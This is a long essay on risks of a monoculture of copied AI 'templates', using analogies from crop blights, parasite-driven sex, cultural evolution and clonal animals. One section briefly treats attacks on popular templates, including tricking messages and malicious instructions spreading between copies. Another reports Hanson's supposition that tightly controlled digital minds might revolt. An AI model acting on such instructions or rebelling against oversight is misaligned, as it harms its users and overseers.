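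Growers then made the replacement variety, Cavendish, a new monoculture. It now supplies over 95% of banana exports, according to *Comparative analysis uncovers the limitations of current molecular detection methods*, although about 85% of all bananas are eaten near where they grow and many of those are other varieties. Panama disease appeared in Cavendish plants in Taiwan in the late 1960s, but researchers didn't identify the new strain, tropical race 4, until the 1990s. *Fusarium Wilt of Banana* notes that research on the disease had declined dramatically after the switch. *Molecular Diagnostics of Banana Fusarium Wilt Targeting Secreted-in-Xylem Genes* reports that by 2019 the new strain had spread through much of Southeast Asia and reached Australia, the Middle East and Mozambique. Colombia confirmed it that year.

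Gros Michel had a resistant replacement that the market accepted, but no such variety was ready to take over from Cavendish. The fungus can also survive in soil for more than 40 years, according to *Transgenic Cavendish bananas with resistance to Fusarium wilt tropical race 4*. One answer is to add resistance to Cavendish by genetic engineering. That would repair the monoculture and keep it in place, and the owner of a popular template would want to do much the same.

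In Ireland, the blight that arrived in 1845 destroyed most of the potato crop within two years. Poor tenants mostly grew the Lumper variety because it gave large harvests on small plots of bad soil. They planted pieces of old potatoes, so the Lumpers were clones as well. But the same blight ruined other varieties across northern Europe, so planting a mixture of the varieties then available would probably not have saved Ireland. The greater danger was that about three million people ate little besides potatoes.

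About a million people died and at least another million emigrated. Politics strongly affected how many died. Ireland went on exporting food during the famine. In the summer of 1847 public soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, but the British government then closed them and left Irish taxpayers to fund relief through overwhelmed workhouses. Farmers later turned to less vulnerable varieties, and from the 1880s they could spray their crops with copper fungicides.

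Sidik writes in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people* that the 1970 American corn blight cost more calories than the Irish famine did. But Americans had plenty of other food, and much of the corn would have gone to livestock. Early in 1971, TIME's *The Farm Plague* warned that the blight might halve that year's harvest, yet expected that most Americans would barely notice. A widespread template failure would likewise be far less harmful if other workers could take over the essential jobs.

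### Rice in mixed rows

These disasters show that uniform crops can fail, but not how much variety would have helped. The best-known field test took place in Yunnan, in southwest China, where the rice blast fungus was destroying about a third of the sticky (glutinous) rice. The newer hybrid rice resisted blast, but sticky rice sold for more. Farmers of vulnerable varieties sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season.

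Zhu Youyong and colleagues describe the trial in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001). They first planted different varieties in neighbouring plots of about 0.07 hectares, but blast was still severe in the vulnerable plots. Farmers in another village instead planted one row of sticky rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, as some of them had done since about 1983, and this worked much better.

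In 1998 farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships (812 hectares), and in 1999 they did so in ten townships (3,342 hectares). At 15 sites in the first year, the researchers divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture, one with only sticky rice and one with only hybrid rice. They measured how much of each grain head the fungus had killed.

| Measure | Result in the mixture |
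|---|---|
| Blast on sticky rice, 1998 | 94% to 99% less severe than in sticky rice alone |
| Blast on hybrid rice, 1998 | 1% to 25% less severe than in hybrid rice alone |
| Blast on hybrid rice, 1999 | 59% less severe on average |
| Yield of sticky rice, plant for plant | 89% higher than in sticky rice alone |
| Total yield per hectare | 826 to 917 kg more than hybrid rice alone |

The 89% comes from the version published in *Nature*, *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (2000). It is the gain for the sticky rice only, not the whole field, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute. Some of the gain in total yield must come from having more plants, because farmers kept the usual rows of hybrid rice and added the sticky rows between them. The fall in disease is the stronger result. By the second year the farmers needed no fungicide on the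 leaves.

Mixing can do so much because it reduces the number of plants each infected plant goes on to infect. If one infected plant would infect four others when all its neighbours are vulnerable, the outbreak quadruples at every step. If four out of five neighbours are resistant, the same plant infects only 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. The vulnerable plants are safer too, because less disease reaches them. In small plots of one variety, most of a plant's neighbours are still its own kind, which may be why the first attempt failed.

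Other factors may have helped in Yunnan. Mew and colleagues' book says the team was still testing whether drier or otherwise different conditions around the plants played a part, and whether plants developed resistance after exposure to the fungus. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* proposes that some blast strains specialise in one of the two main kinds of rice and spread poorly on the other. Some benefits of mixing may have little to do with disease. *Upland rice varietal mixtures in Madagascar* found that grain yields at two sites were 45% higher in mixtures than in single varieties, even though blast didn't reach the grain heads at one site and had an incidence of only 6% at the other.

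A crop can be varied without customers noticing. Japan's most prized ordinary rice, Koshihikari, was vulnerable to blast. Breeders in Niigata made several versions that taste the same but differ in their resistance to blast, and farmers planted mixtures of them on 94,000 hectares in 2005. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how the region monitors local strains of blast and adjusts the mixture to match. The code scrambling in Windows Vista is the closest equivalent in software. An owner of templates could try to make copies with the same skills but different weaknesses, though nobody yet knows how to vary a mind's weaknesses as precisely as breeders can vary a few genes.

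### The Red Queen

A population that reproduces by cloning can grow faster than one that reproduces sexually. Suppose a female who clones herself and a female who mates each have two surviving offspring. The cloning female has two daughters, while the mating female has, on average, one daughter and one son. If the two kinds of female start in equal numbers, the cloning females outnumber the others by about a thousand to one after ten generations. Yet most animals and plants reproduce sexually at least some of the time.

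One leading explanation is the Red Queen hypothesis. *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* explains that parasites put the most pressure on whichever type of host is common, because a parasite that can infect that type has the most places to live and multiplies. Rare types then suffer less and leave more offspring, until one of them becomes common and parasites adapt to it. Sex keeps producing new combinations of resistance genes, while a clone passes the combination it already has to all its descendants.

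In one New Zealand freshwater snail, some females reproduce sexually and others clone themselves, often in the same places, which makes the species well suited to testing this. A parasitic worm sterilises the snails it infects. According to *Exposure to parasites increases promiscuity in a freshwater snail*, earlier studies found that the parasites selected against common genotypes and were strongly adapted to their local snails. The paper tested whether sexual females exposed to the parasite's eggs would mate more often and with more partners, which would give their young more varied genes. Exposure did make them more promiscuous.

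A snail in Kenya that carries the parasite that causes schistosomiasis, a serious human disease, shows a similar pattern. In a natural population, researchers found infection in 52.4% of snails whose genotype appeared more than once, but only 19.3% of snails with a unique one. *Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population* cautions that snails of some genotypes may live longer and so have more time to catch the parasite. Such a survey also can't establish whether having a common genotype led to the infections.

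In 2011, Levi Morran and colleagues published an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. They used a tiny roundworm, *C. elegans*, whose hermaphrodites can fertilise their own eggs or mate with males. Self-fertilisation isn't cloning, but each generation it removes about half of the differences between an animal's paired chromosomes, so less than a thousandth is left after ten generations. The team exposed worm populations to a harmful bacterium. In some populations the bacterium could evolve along with the worms, while in others it did not adapt to them.

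The review *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* reports that when the bacterium could evolve, mating with males became more common and worm populations that could only fertilise themselves died out. When the bacterium did not adapt to the worms, the males disappeared. So variety helped the worms only while the bacterium kept adapting.

The result depends on the parasite, though. In *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment with a different bacterium, and males became less common because the infection hurt them more than it hurt the hermaphrodites. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe another limit in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*. A mild parasite doesn't do enough damage for the benefits of sex to outweigh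 its disadvantages.

### Muller's ratchet

Clones face a threat from harmful mutations as well as from parasites. Copying DNA sometimes introduces these mutations, and a clone passes all of the ones it has on to its offspring. Suppose a population has 10,000 clones, each newborn gains 0.1 new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving offspring by 2%. In the standard model, the average animal ends up with 0.1/0.02 = 5 harmful mutations. The share with none is *e*⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, which is about 67 animals.

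One bad winter could kill all 67. The best remaining animals would then have one harmful mutation each, and their descendants could have fewer only if a rare mutation reversed an earlier one. Later that group might die out too. This process is called Muller's ratchet because a ratchet turns only one way. With sex, if two parents each have one faulty copy of a different gene, on average a quarter of their children will inherit neither fault.

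The prediction that clonal lineages are short-lived mostly holds. Many species have become asexual, but their lineages usually go extinct quickly. *Using asexual vertebrates to study genome evolution and animal physiology* (2020) reports that genetic studies tend to find more harmful mutations in asexual lineages.

The best-known exceptions are the bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in fresh water. *Comparative genomics of bdelloid rotifers* describes a group of over 500 species that has apparently gone without sex for tens of millions of years. Nobody has conclusively found a male among the hundreds of thousands of bdelloids examined. But *Genomic signatures of recombination in a natural population of the bdelloid rotifer* (2020) found signs that individuals of one species exchange genes, and *Evolutionary dynamics of transposable elements in bdelloid rotifers* (2021) calls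 the evidence for strict, ancient asexuality uncertain. Some mites and small crustaceans also seem to have lasted a long time without sex, though one of the mites has rare males, which appear to be sterile.

If these animals really do without sex, something else must remove their harmful mutations. One candidate is gene conversion, where a cell overwrites one chromosome's version of a gene with the version on the matching chromosome. An animal with one good and one faulty version can then have some descendants with two good versions, which do well, and others with two faulty ones, which die out. Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion*, modelled this and found that it can remove harmful mutations, especially those that do little harm until both versions are faulty. But clearing mutations throughout the genome seemed to need higher rates of gene conversion than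 researchers have measured.

Most bdelloid species can survive being completely dried out for days or weeks, and occasionally for years. Some biologists think they escape fungal infections by drying up and blowing away, because the fungus tolerates drought less well than they do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Muller's ratchet hardly applies to templates. Computers can copy a file, check that every bit matches, and try again if one doesn't. The owner can also keep the original and make every new copy from it. In the example above, this would be like keeping one faultless animal alive forever as the parent of every generation. Something like the ratchet could still happen if an owner built each version by retraining the previous one and harmful side effects piled up. Going back to an old file would remove those side effects, but also the skills added since.

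The parasite comparison fits much better, because attackers have good reason to study the most widely used template. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a message that tricks a certain template, and each copy that falls for it earns the attacker $10. The attack is profitable only if it can reach more than 100,000 copies. A rare template is then safe for the same reason as a rare snail, unless its few copies guard something valuable.

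Rarity protects a template much less if the same attack works on other templates. Mew and colleagues note in their book that the rice blast fungus can infect more than 50 species of grass. Today's AI models make many of the same mistakes, so an attack designed for a popular one might also work on others.

The protection that variety gives also depends on how an attack spreads. Rice blast spreads from plant to plant, so resistant rows protect the vulnerable rows beside them. Copies that send each other messages could pass on a malicious instruction in the same way, and mixing templates within each team could stop it. But an attacker who can write to every copy directly doesn't need the copies to infect each other. If a vulnerable template does one-fifth of the work, the damage is then limited to that fifth, but each of its copies is in as much danger as before. The 94% reduction in Yunnan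 is therefore a poor guide to how much variety would protect public-facing AI systems.

In nature, rare types spread because they leave more offspring, but a rare template gets more copies only if employers choose it. An employer who chooses one is somewhat safer from attack, but part of the benefit goes to everyone else, because outbreaks are smaller. The employer also bears the whole loss if the rare template is less able. Farmers in Yunnan took up mixed planting quickly, partly because it raised their own incomes, and by 2000 it covered 42,500 hectares. Banana exporters had no such reason to mix varieties, and they replaced Gros Michel with another single clone.

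Templates could be repaired far faster than crops. Corn growers needed two years to get enough resistant seed, while CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes. But attacks can also spread faster through computers than spores do through fields. The corn blight took about six months to cross the eastern United States, which gave scientists time to work out the cause. Winter and a cool summer then held it back, but seasons would not slow an attack on software.

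A quick repair also requires knowing what is wrong. If the fault in a template is too deep to find, its owner needs a different template that can do the same work, as banana growers needed Cavendish. Storing a spare would cost little, but after decades in storage it wouldn't know how to do the current job.

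## Would a population of copies still produce new ideas and cultures?

Even if the copies worked reliably, they could run out of new things to try. This is more likely if invention comes mostly from having different minds than if it comes mostly from having many.

### More minds that know more

Dwarkesh Patel makes the hopeful case in *What fully automated firms will look like*. People build on what earlier generations learned, but every newcomer spends years or decades learning it again because nobody can copy knowledge into a brain. Patel notes that top achievers in many fields are getting older, perhaps because it takes longer to reach the frontier of knowledge. A copy would start at the frontier, and he expects copies to share whatever they learn almost perfectly, including know-how that people struggle to put into words.

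A company with millions of copied workers would have many more chances to invent something, by lucky mistake or deliberate experiment. Suppose each researcher has a one-in-a-million chance per year of stumbling on an unexpected but useful combination of drugs. A thousand researchers would need about a thousand years on average to find it, while a billion copies would find it about a thousand times in the first year.

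But suppose only one kind of mind in a thousand would ever think of trying that combination. A single template then has a 0.1% chance of being the right kind, and copying it a billion times doesn't change that chance. A thousand templates picked at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one of the right kind.

Similar minds can also waste effort by trying the same approaches. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 approaches at random, they will try about 63 different ones. If 80 of them pick the same favourite and the rest pick at random, the group will try only about 19. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, AI models compared time to a river about 80% of the time. Copies in one company could avoid duplication by dividing up the approaches, but only those that at least one copy has thought of.

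Patel expects specialised copies to differ in their skills but share most of their factual knowledge, because storing facts takes so few resources. Shared knowledge would help a physicist copy and a plumber copy work together, but it would also remove one source of the variety found among human experts, who usually know different things.

### Can a varied team beat the best one?

The best-known argument for varied teams is *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page (2004). In their model, a problem has many possible solutions, some better than others. A problem solver starts from any solution and moves to a better one if they can find one. Members of a team take turns until nobody can improve the result.

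For example, suppose there are four designs for a bridge, worth 0, 60, 80 and 100. Ann can turn either of the two worst designs into the one worth 80, but can't improve that one. Ben can turn the worst design into the one worth 60 and the one worth 80 into the best, but he can't improve the one worth 60. Starting from a random design, Ann gets 85 on average and Ben gets 80. Ten copies of Ann working together still average 85, because they all get stuck at the same design. Ann and Ben working together always reach 100.

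Hong and Page proved more generally that if a company draws enough candidates at random, with each kind of solver turning up many times, a randomly chosen team will eventually beat an equally large team of the ablest candidates. They assumed that no solver always finds the best solution, that for every other solution some solver can improve it, and that one solver has the highest average. In their computer simulations, each solver searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Ten random solvers averaged about 94.5 out of a possible 100, and the ten ablest averaged about 92.6.

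The mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated, because solvers can cycle between solutions of equal value. Ruling out such ties repairs it, but she argued that the repaired theorem is trivial. A large enough random team includes every kind of solver, and the theorem assumes that for every imperfect solution there is a solver who can improve it, so the team can't get stuck. The team of the best solvers does worse because it consists entirely of copies of the single best one.

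This is a serious objection to using the theorem as hiring advice, since no company can hire ten copies of its best engineer. But a company using templates could, so the theorem's odd comparison fits a template monoculture better than it fits any human team.

This result still doesn't show that a team of copies would lose in practice. It assumes that someone available can improve every imperfect solution, which isn't guaranteed for real problems. The solvers in the model also follow fixed rules, whereas a stuck copy could try something at random or look at the problem again after a different job. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulations with smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, and found that the ablest solvers could beat the random team.

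### Tasmania and the loss of skills

Patel supports his case with the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes societies as "collective brains" that innovate faster when ideas flow easily among many people. By the same reasoning, a population that is too small may lose skills it already has. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used this idea to explain what happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. According to Henrich, Tasmanians then lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over about 8,000 years.

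In Henrich's model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Copying is hard, so most learners end up worse than the expert, but a few do better by luck or talent. A large population is more likely to include someone who matches or surpasses the expert, and that person becomes the model for the next generation. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

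where α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how much learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from each other. The constant and the logarithm come from the distribution that Henrich assumed for learners' results.

Suppose β is 1. If α is 5 for a simple skill such as sharpening a stick, any population above about 83 people will keep or improve it. If α is 9 for a difficult skill such as building a boat, the population must be above about 4,550. An island with 1,000 people would get better at sharpening sticks and gradually forget how to build boats.

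In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute both the history and the model. They write that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Making one took a few simple steps, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making more difficult things, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters. A model that predicts the loss of the hardest skills first doesn't explain this.

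Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the link between population size and cultural complexity disappears in simulations where everyone does so. They found eight studies that tested both population size and at least one rival explanation for differences in toolkits or other signs of cultural complexity. Two found this link and six did not. In four of those six, the only factor that predicted complexity was environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food.

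Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only a tenth of the time, skills improve or decline a tenth as fast, but the population size below which they decline stays the same. They also argued that the relevant measure is the number of people who share information, not the census population, since a small tribe that trades with its neighbours may learn from thousands of people. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little depended on it.

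The critics seem to be right about Tasmania, because one abandoned tool that was easy to make is poor evidence of a general decline. The wider claim about population size has more support. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups, although Collard later co-wrote the critique. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes a suggestion that population size may predict toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

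Copies would be unlikely to lose skills in the way Henrich describes. A new copy inherits its template's skills exactly, so α is zero and the formula becomes β(0.577 + ln *N*). Skills then only improve, but a larger population speeds this up surprisingly little. A billion minds improve about 2.8 times as fast as a thousand. If the billion are so alike that their results vary only a third as much, they lose this advantage and improve slightly more slowly than the thousand. This is one model of one skill, and a billion minds could work on far more skills at once.

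### When sharing everything slows a group down

Copies that share everything they learn also risk agreeing too early. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in Montpellier, who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 attempts to make the best remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time.

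Players could make 56 mixtures from the six starting ingredients, and two of these each produced a new ingredient that could be used in better mixtures. One led to a series of discoveries that Derex and Boyd called A1, A2 and A3, and the other to B1, B2 and B3. The two paths worked equally well at first. But a player could go beyond the third step only by combining A3 with B3, as a wheelbarrow combines a wheel with a lever.

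In 12 of the groups, every player saw the results of the other five after each attempt. Each of the other 12 groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns joining another pair for three attempts and then went back to their own.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 92% |
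| B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

All seven groups that discovered both paths went on to combine them, and none of them was fully connected. If the two arrangements were equally good, a gap of seven groups to none would arise by chance only about once in 200 tries. The fully connected groups did better early on, but they reached their best results after 35 attempts on average and then stopped improving. Players usually adopted a better ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group followed whoever was ahead. After that, a player who switched to the other path would have scored less for a while.

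The result depends on the design of the game. Players had to combine two paths, and nobody could jump straight to the end of either. Derex and Boyd mention an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which players searched a map for the best spot and could move anywhere, and better-connected groups did better. Learning from others was also easy in the game, whereas small isolated groups outside the laboratory may forget things, so Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) later used a model and also found that an intermediate amount was best.

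Copies that shared everything at once would be like the fully connected groups. But their owner could separate them far more easily than anyone can separate people, by running several teams that don't communicate and later combining what they learned. This works only if the teams do different things. If each of three pairs in Derex and Boyd's game were equally likely to take either path, all three would take the same one a quarter of the time. This happened in three of the 12 partly connected groups. With three pairs of copies, each pair having a 90% chance of taking path A, all three would take the same path 73% of the time.

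Even the students shared a slight bias of this kind. Derex and Boyd think A3 was the more common discovery because people tend to combine ingredients with warm colours.

### Would digital minds have cultures of their own?

Hanson thinks norms and marks of status are harder to improve than tools. One person can try a new phone alone, but can't easily try a new rule about when to marry if everyone nearby follows the old one. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that norms improve mostly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones shrink or copy the others. He believes the world now has too few distinct cultures and too little competition between them, while each culture changes quickly from within, so norms could drift in harmful directions. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually stop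 innovation.

Hanson thinks digital minds would fix the shortage of people, but he is less sure that they would fix cultural drift. He expects selection between their cultures to be much stronger. If wages fall about as low as in his em scenario, groups with bad habits could die out through poverty, disease or war. He is unsure how varied the cultures would be. Cheap communication and large cities would push digital minds towards one world culture, but human groups might respond differently to their arrival and so produce new cultures.

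Hanson also worries that humans who fear digital minds will control them too tightly. Digital minds that were in effect slaves might be unable to form separate cultures with their own norms. The whole civilisation would then keep drifting until they revolted. He considers this a neglected downside of work on AI safety.

Even harsh selection can't do much with cultures that are all alike. If every clan came from the same few originals and followed the same customs, poverty would show that the customs were failing, but no clan would have better ones to copy. A commenter asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent poverty, war and especially disease. If it could, selection would be weaker than Hanson expects.

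Copies of one template could still develop many cultures. People are genetically very similar, yet they have produced thousands of languages and widely varying customs. But copies of an adult would start with that adult's culture, whereas babies learn one from scratch. A clan copied from a Norwegian, for example, would have to unlearn some Norwegian habits to develop a different culture.

### AI models that learn from each other

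Current AI models learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, so researchers can study a crude kind of cultural drift in the laboratory. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, tested what happens when one model writes most of that text. They used eight small open models from six organisations. In each of five rounds, all eight models wrote short texts, which Liu and Han mixed into a pool of 2,100. They then retrained each model on the pool, starting from its original weights each time. They varied how much of the pool came from Phi-2, a Microsoft model.

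The eight models changed together. When each supplied an equal share of the text, the rate of common words such as "the" and "of" in their writing fell from 211 per thousand words to 78. None of the models started repeating itself. Giving Phi-2 a larger share didn't make the other models write more like it, even when it supplied 90% of the text.

Phi-2 mostly slowed the models' drift. Liu and Han split the extra difference it made into delay along the models' shared path and departure from that path. When Phi-2 wrote 90% of the text, delay made up 72% of the total in one run and 64% in another, and the group ended about two and a half rounds behind. At a 50% share, the two parts were about equal. The effect depended on which model dominated, as the group slowed little, if at all, when Qwen3-1.7B wrote half the text. Human writing also slowed the drift. When it filled half the pool, the models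 drifted 42% less than when Phi-2 wrote half and there was no human text.

The direction came from a setting that all eight models shared. Liu and Han had discouraged the models from reusing words, and common words are the ones that writers reuse most. When they removed this setting, the models used more common words each round instead of fewer, and began to repeat themselves. A shared training method might therefore shape a population of AI models more than the largest supplier does, and market shares would not show this.

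The experiment was a mild test of the danger because each model restarted from its original weights, so Phi-2's influence couldn't build up inside the others. Real developers often build on their previous models, and Liu and Han say that more training might make the other models more like the supplier. They also cite Hodel and West (2025), who found that models deteriorated faster when fewer of them divided up a fixed body of text, since this reduced variety.

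### What happens to people who use the same AI

People already use a few AI models in their work, so researchers can check whether the results are becoming more alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. Everyone in a contest works on the same task, which makes the programs easy to compare.

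Many of these programs contain a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams' novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 91.9% by May 2026.

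Burtch then compared the literal text of the programs, such as the names of variables, and used embeddings to compare their general approach. After ChatGPT's release, the text of programs in the same contest became steadily more alike, but the similarity of their approaches did not change significantly. The text converged most in routine parts, such as loading data and drawing charts, and the choice of machine-learning methods did not converge. The pattern was the same among contestants who had been competing since before ChatGPT.

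Some evidence suggests that the split between wording and approach isn't clean. In contests where more of the programs seemed to contain AI-written comments, approaches were also somewhat more alike. That effect was about half as large as the effect on wording, and a second measure of variety in approach showed no significant change.

Burtch's explanation is that people chose the approach themselves and left the details to the AI, so only the details became alike. This is fairly reassuring about people who use AI as an assistant, though Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something others missed. It is less reassuring about a population of copies, because if copies do the whole job, nobody else chooses the approach unless the copies' employers or customers ask for different ones.

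Personalised assistants might preserve some variety in style. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who settle somewhere between their own style and that of an AI model. Suppose one writer would naturally use contractions in 10% of sentences and another in 50%, while the model uses them in 20%. If both give the model's style three-quarters of the weight, they end up at 17.5% and 27.5%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to 10.

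If the developer keeps retraining the model on what the two writers produce, the model moves to their natural average of 30%, and they settle at 25% and 35%, still 10 points apart. Thejaswi and colleagues found that giving each writer a model that also learns from that writer's own text can keep their styles distinct. They also showed that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, because each benefits from sounding clear and conventional but doesn't consider the value others get from an unusual voice. Their analysis covers only style, and its simulations use invented data. A personalised assistant could still offer every writer the same ideas in a different voice.

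### What sets the rate of new ideas

Four things affect how quickly a population of copies would have new ideas: the number of minds, the differences in their starting points, the differences in their later experiences, and how freely they communicate. Copying makes minds plentiful, and their owners can control how much they communicate. Different starting points are harder to get, because each new template requires another scan or expensive training run. Varied experience costs less, since an employer can send copies to different jobs. But a central model that absorbed what every copy learned each night, as Patel imagines, would soon make their knowledge alike again.

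The limiting factor depends on the problem. If a computer can check an answer, as with many mathematical proofs, copies can try huge numbers of ideas and keep the ones that work, so having more copies helps a great deal. If researchers must wait five years for a clinical trial, more copies don't shorten the wait. Different starting points probably help most when the hard part is noticing that a question is worth asking, because a mind that would never ask it doesn't know that anything is missing.

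Having many teams can partly make up for a lack of variety if the owner keeps the teams apart. If each team has a 90% chance of taking the popular path, three separate teams have only a 27% chance of exploring both paths between them. Ten teams have a 65% chance, and fifty have more than 99%. But Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups were ahead for the first half of the game, so a company that needed results soon would be tempted to connect everyone. And if the copies would never take the other path, adding teams wouldn't help, and the owner would need a different template.

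## Do copies grow apart on their own?

Copies of one template could become different just by living different lives. If this *divergence* went far enough, a template monoculture would end on its own, and an owner might not need a second template.

Copies of a mind can quickly come to differ in some ways but may stay alike in others. Suppose a company makes two copies of an accountant and sends one to a shipping firm and the other to a hospital. Within a year they will know different rules and feel loyal to different colleagues, and neither could do the other's job without training. But both may still avoid arguments, have the same gift for spotting patterns in figures, and miss the same kind of fraud because the original accountant would never have thought of it. If a firm asks one copy to check the other's work, their different memories don't guarantee that they will have different blind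 spots.

### What twins show

Nobody has observed how copied minds change as they age. The nearest human case is identical twins, who start with the same DNA. Researchers compare them with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Willems (2019) combined 31 studies of self-control and found a correlation of 0.58 between identical twins and 0.28 between fraternal twins. Doubling the gap gives an estimated heritability of 60%, meaning that 60% of the differences in self-control between people go with differences in their genes. This estimate assumes that both kinds of twins had equally similar upbringings.

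A much larger meta-analysis by Polderman and colleagues (2015) covers 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications, with about 14.6 million pairs of twins, many of them counted more than once. The average heritability was 49%. *Missing compared to what?*, which reviews the meta-analysis, attributes another 17% of the variation to the environment that twins share, such as their home. Together, these figures imply an average correlation between identical twins of about 0.66. The remaining 34% of the variation comes from whatever makes identical twins differ.

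The resemblance is weaker for personality. *Identical genetic influences underpin behavior problems in adolescence* reports correlations between identical twins of 0.27 for agreeableness, 0.29 for neuroticism, 0.36 for openness and 0.39 for extraversion. These figures make twins look more different than they are, because personality questionnaires are imprecise. If the same person's scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.7, a measured correlation of 0.35 between twins implies a true one of 0.5. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* notes that the variation researchers call "non-shared environment" includes this measurement error, new mutations and random changes in how genes are switched on.

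Still, two people with the same genes and the same parents can have noticeably different temperaments. This is only partly encouraging about copies, because twins grow their brains separately, starting before birth, and already differ by the time anyone can test them. Two copies of an adult start from the same finished brain, with a correlation of 1 on every trait.

### Identical mice and cloned fish

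Animal experiments can control the environment far better than twin studies. In 2013 Freund and colleagues put 40 genetically identical female mice, about a month old, into one large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Radio tags and 20 antennas tracked each mouse for three months. The team then calculated each mouse's "roaming entropy", which is low if the mouse keeps to a few places and high if it spreads its time evenly over the enclosure. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints the study with notes.

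Some mice roamed widely and others stuck to a few spots. The variance between mice in total roaming was 22 times as large at the end of the experiment as after the first quarter. But the score was a running total, so the variance would have risen 16-fold even if the differences between the mice had never grown. A mouse that is one point above average in every quarter ends up four points above average in the total, and variance is calculated from the square of that difference.

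Better evidence comes from *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, where researchers tracked 38 mice for 12 weeks and calculated the score separately for each period. The differences between mice still increased. Some kept exploring throughout, while others settled down.

Freund and colleagues also found that mice that roamed more widely had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons, but the correlation doesn't show whether the roaming or the new neurons came first.

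How much identical animals diverge can depend on their environment. Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 genetically identical mice in a rich enclosure with 40 in plain cages. After 15 weeks, the mice in the rich enclosure differed more from each other in how they explored, how many new neurons survived and how thick one part of the cortex was, but not in body weight, blood chemistry or the size of the hippocampus. They also varied more at first in how long they could stay on a rotating rod, but this difference faded as both groups practised. Copies in rich environments might likewise diverge in some ways and not others, and training them all for the same task could undo some of the divergence.

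The mice lived together, so one mouse's habits could push another into different ones. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) removed that influence in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. The team put some newborns straight into separate compartments and kept others with three siblings for 7 or 28 days before separating them. At seven weeks, the team filmed each of the 94 fish four times, swimming alone in an open tank.

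Clonal fish raised alike still behaved differently from one another, and a fish that swam a lot in one test tended to do so in the next. Lasting differences between fish made up 35% of the variation in activity among those isolated from birth, 35% among those with a week of company and 29% among those with four weeks. The estimates are rough (the first could be anywhere from 13% to 52%), but the fish clearly didn't need company to develop these differences. The fish varied about as much as the team had seen in a related species that isn't clonal.

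Later experiments suggest that much of this individuality starts before birth. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 of these fish every three seconds during daylight for their first ten weeks (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day, lasting differences between fish already made up 65% of the variation in hourly swimming speed. The differences then widened, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth.

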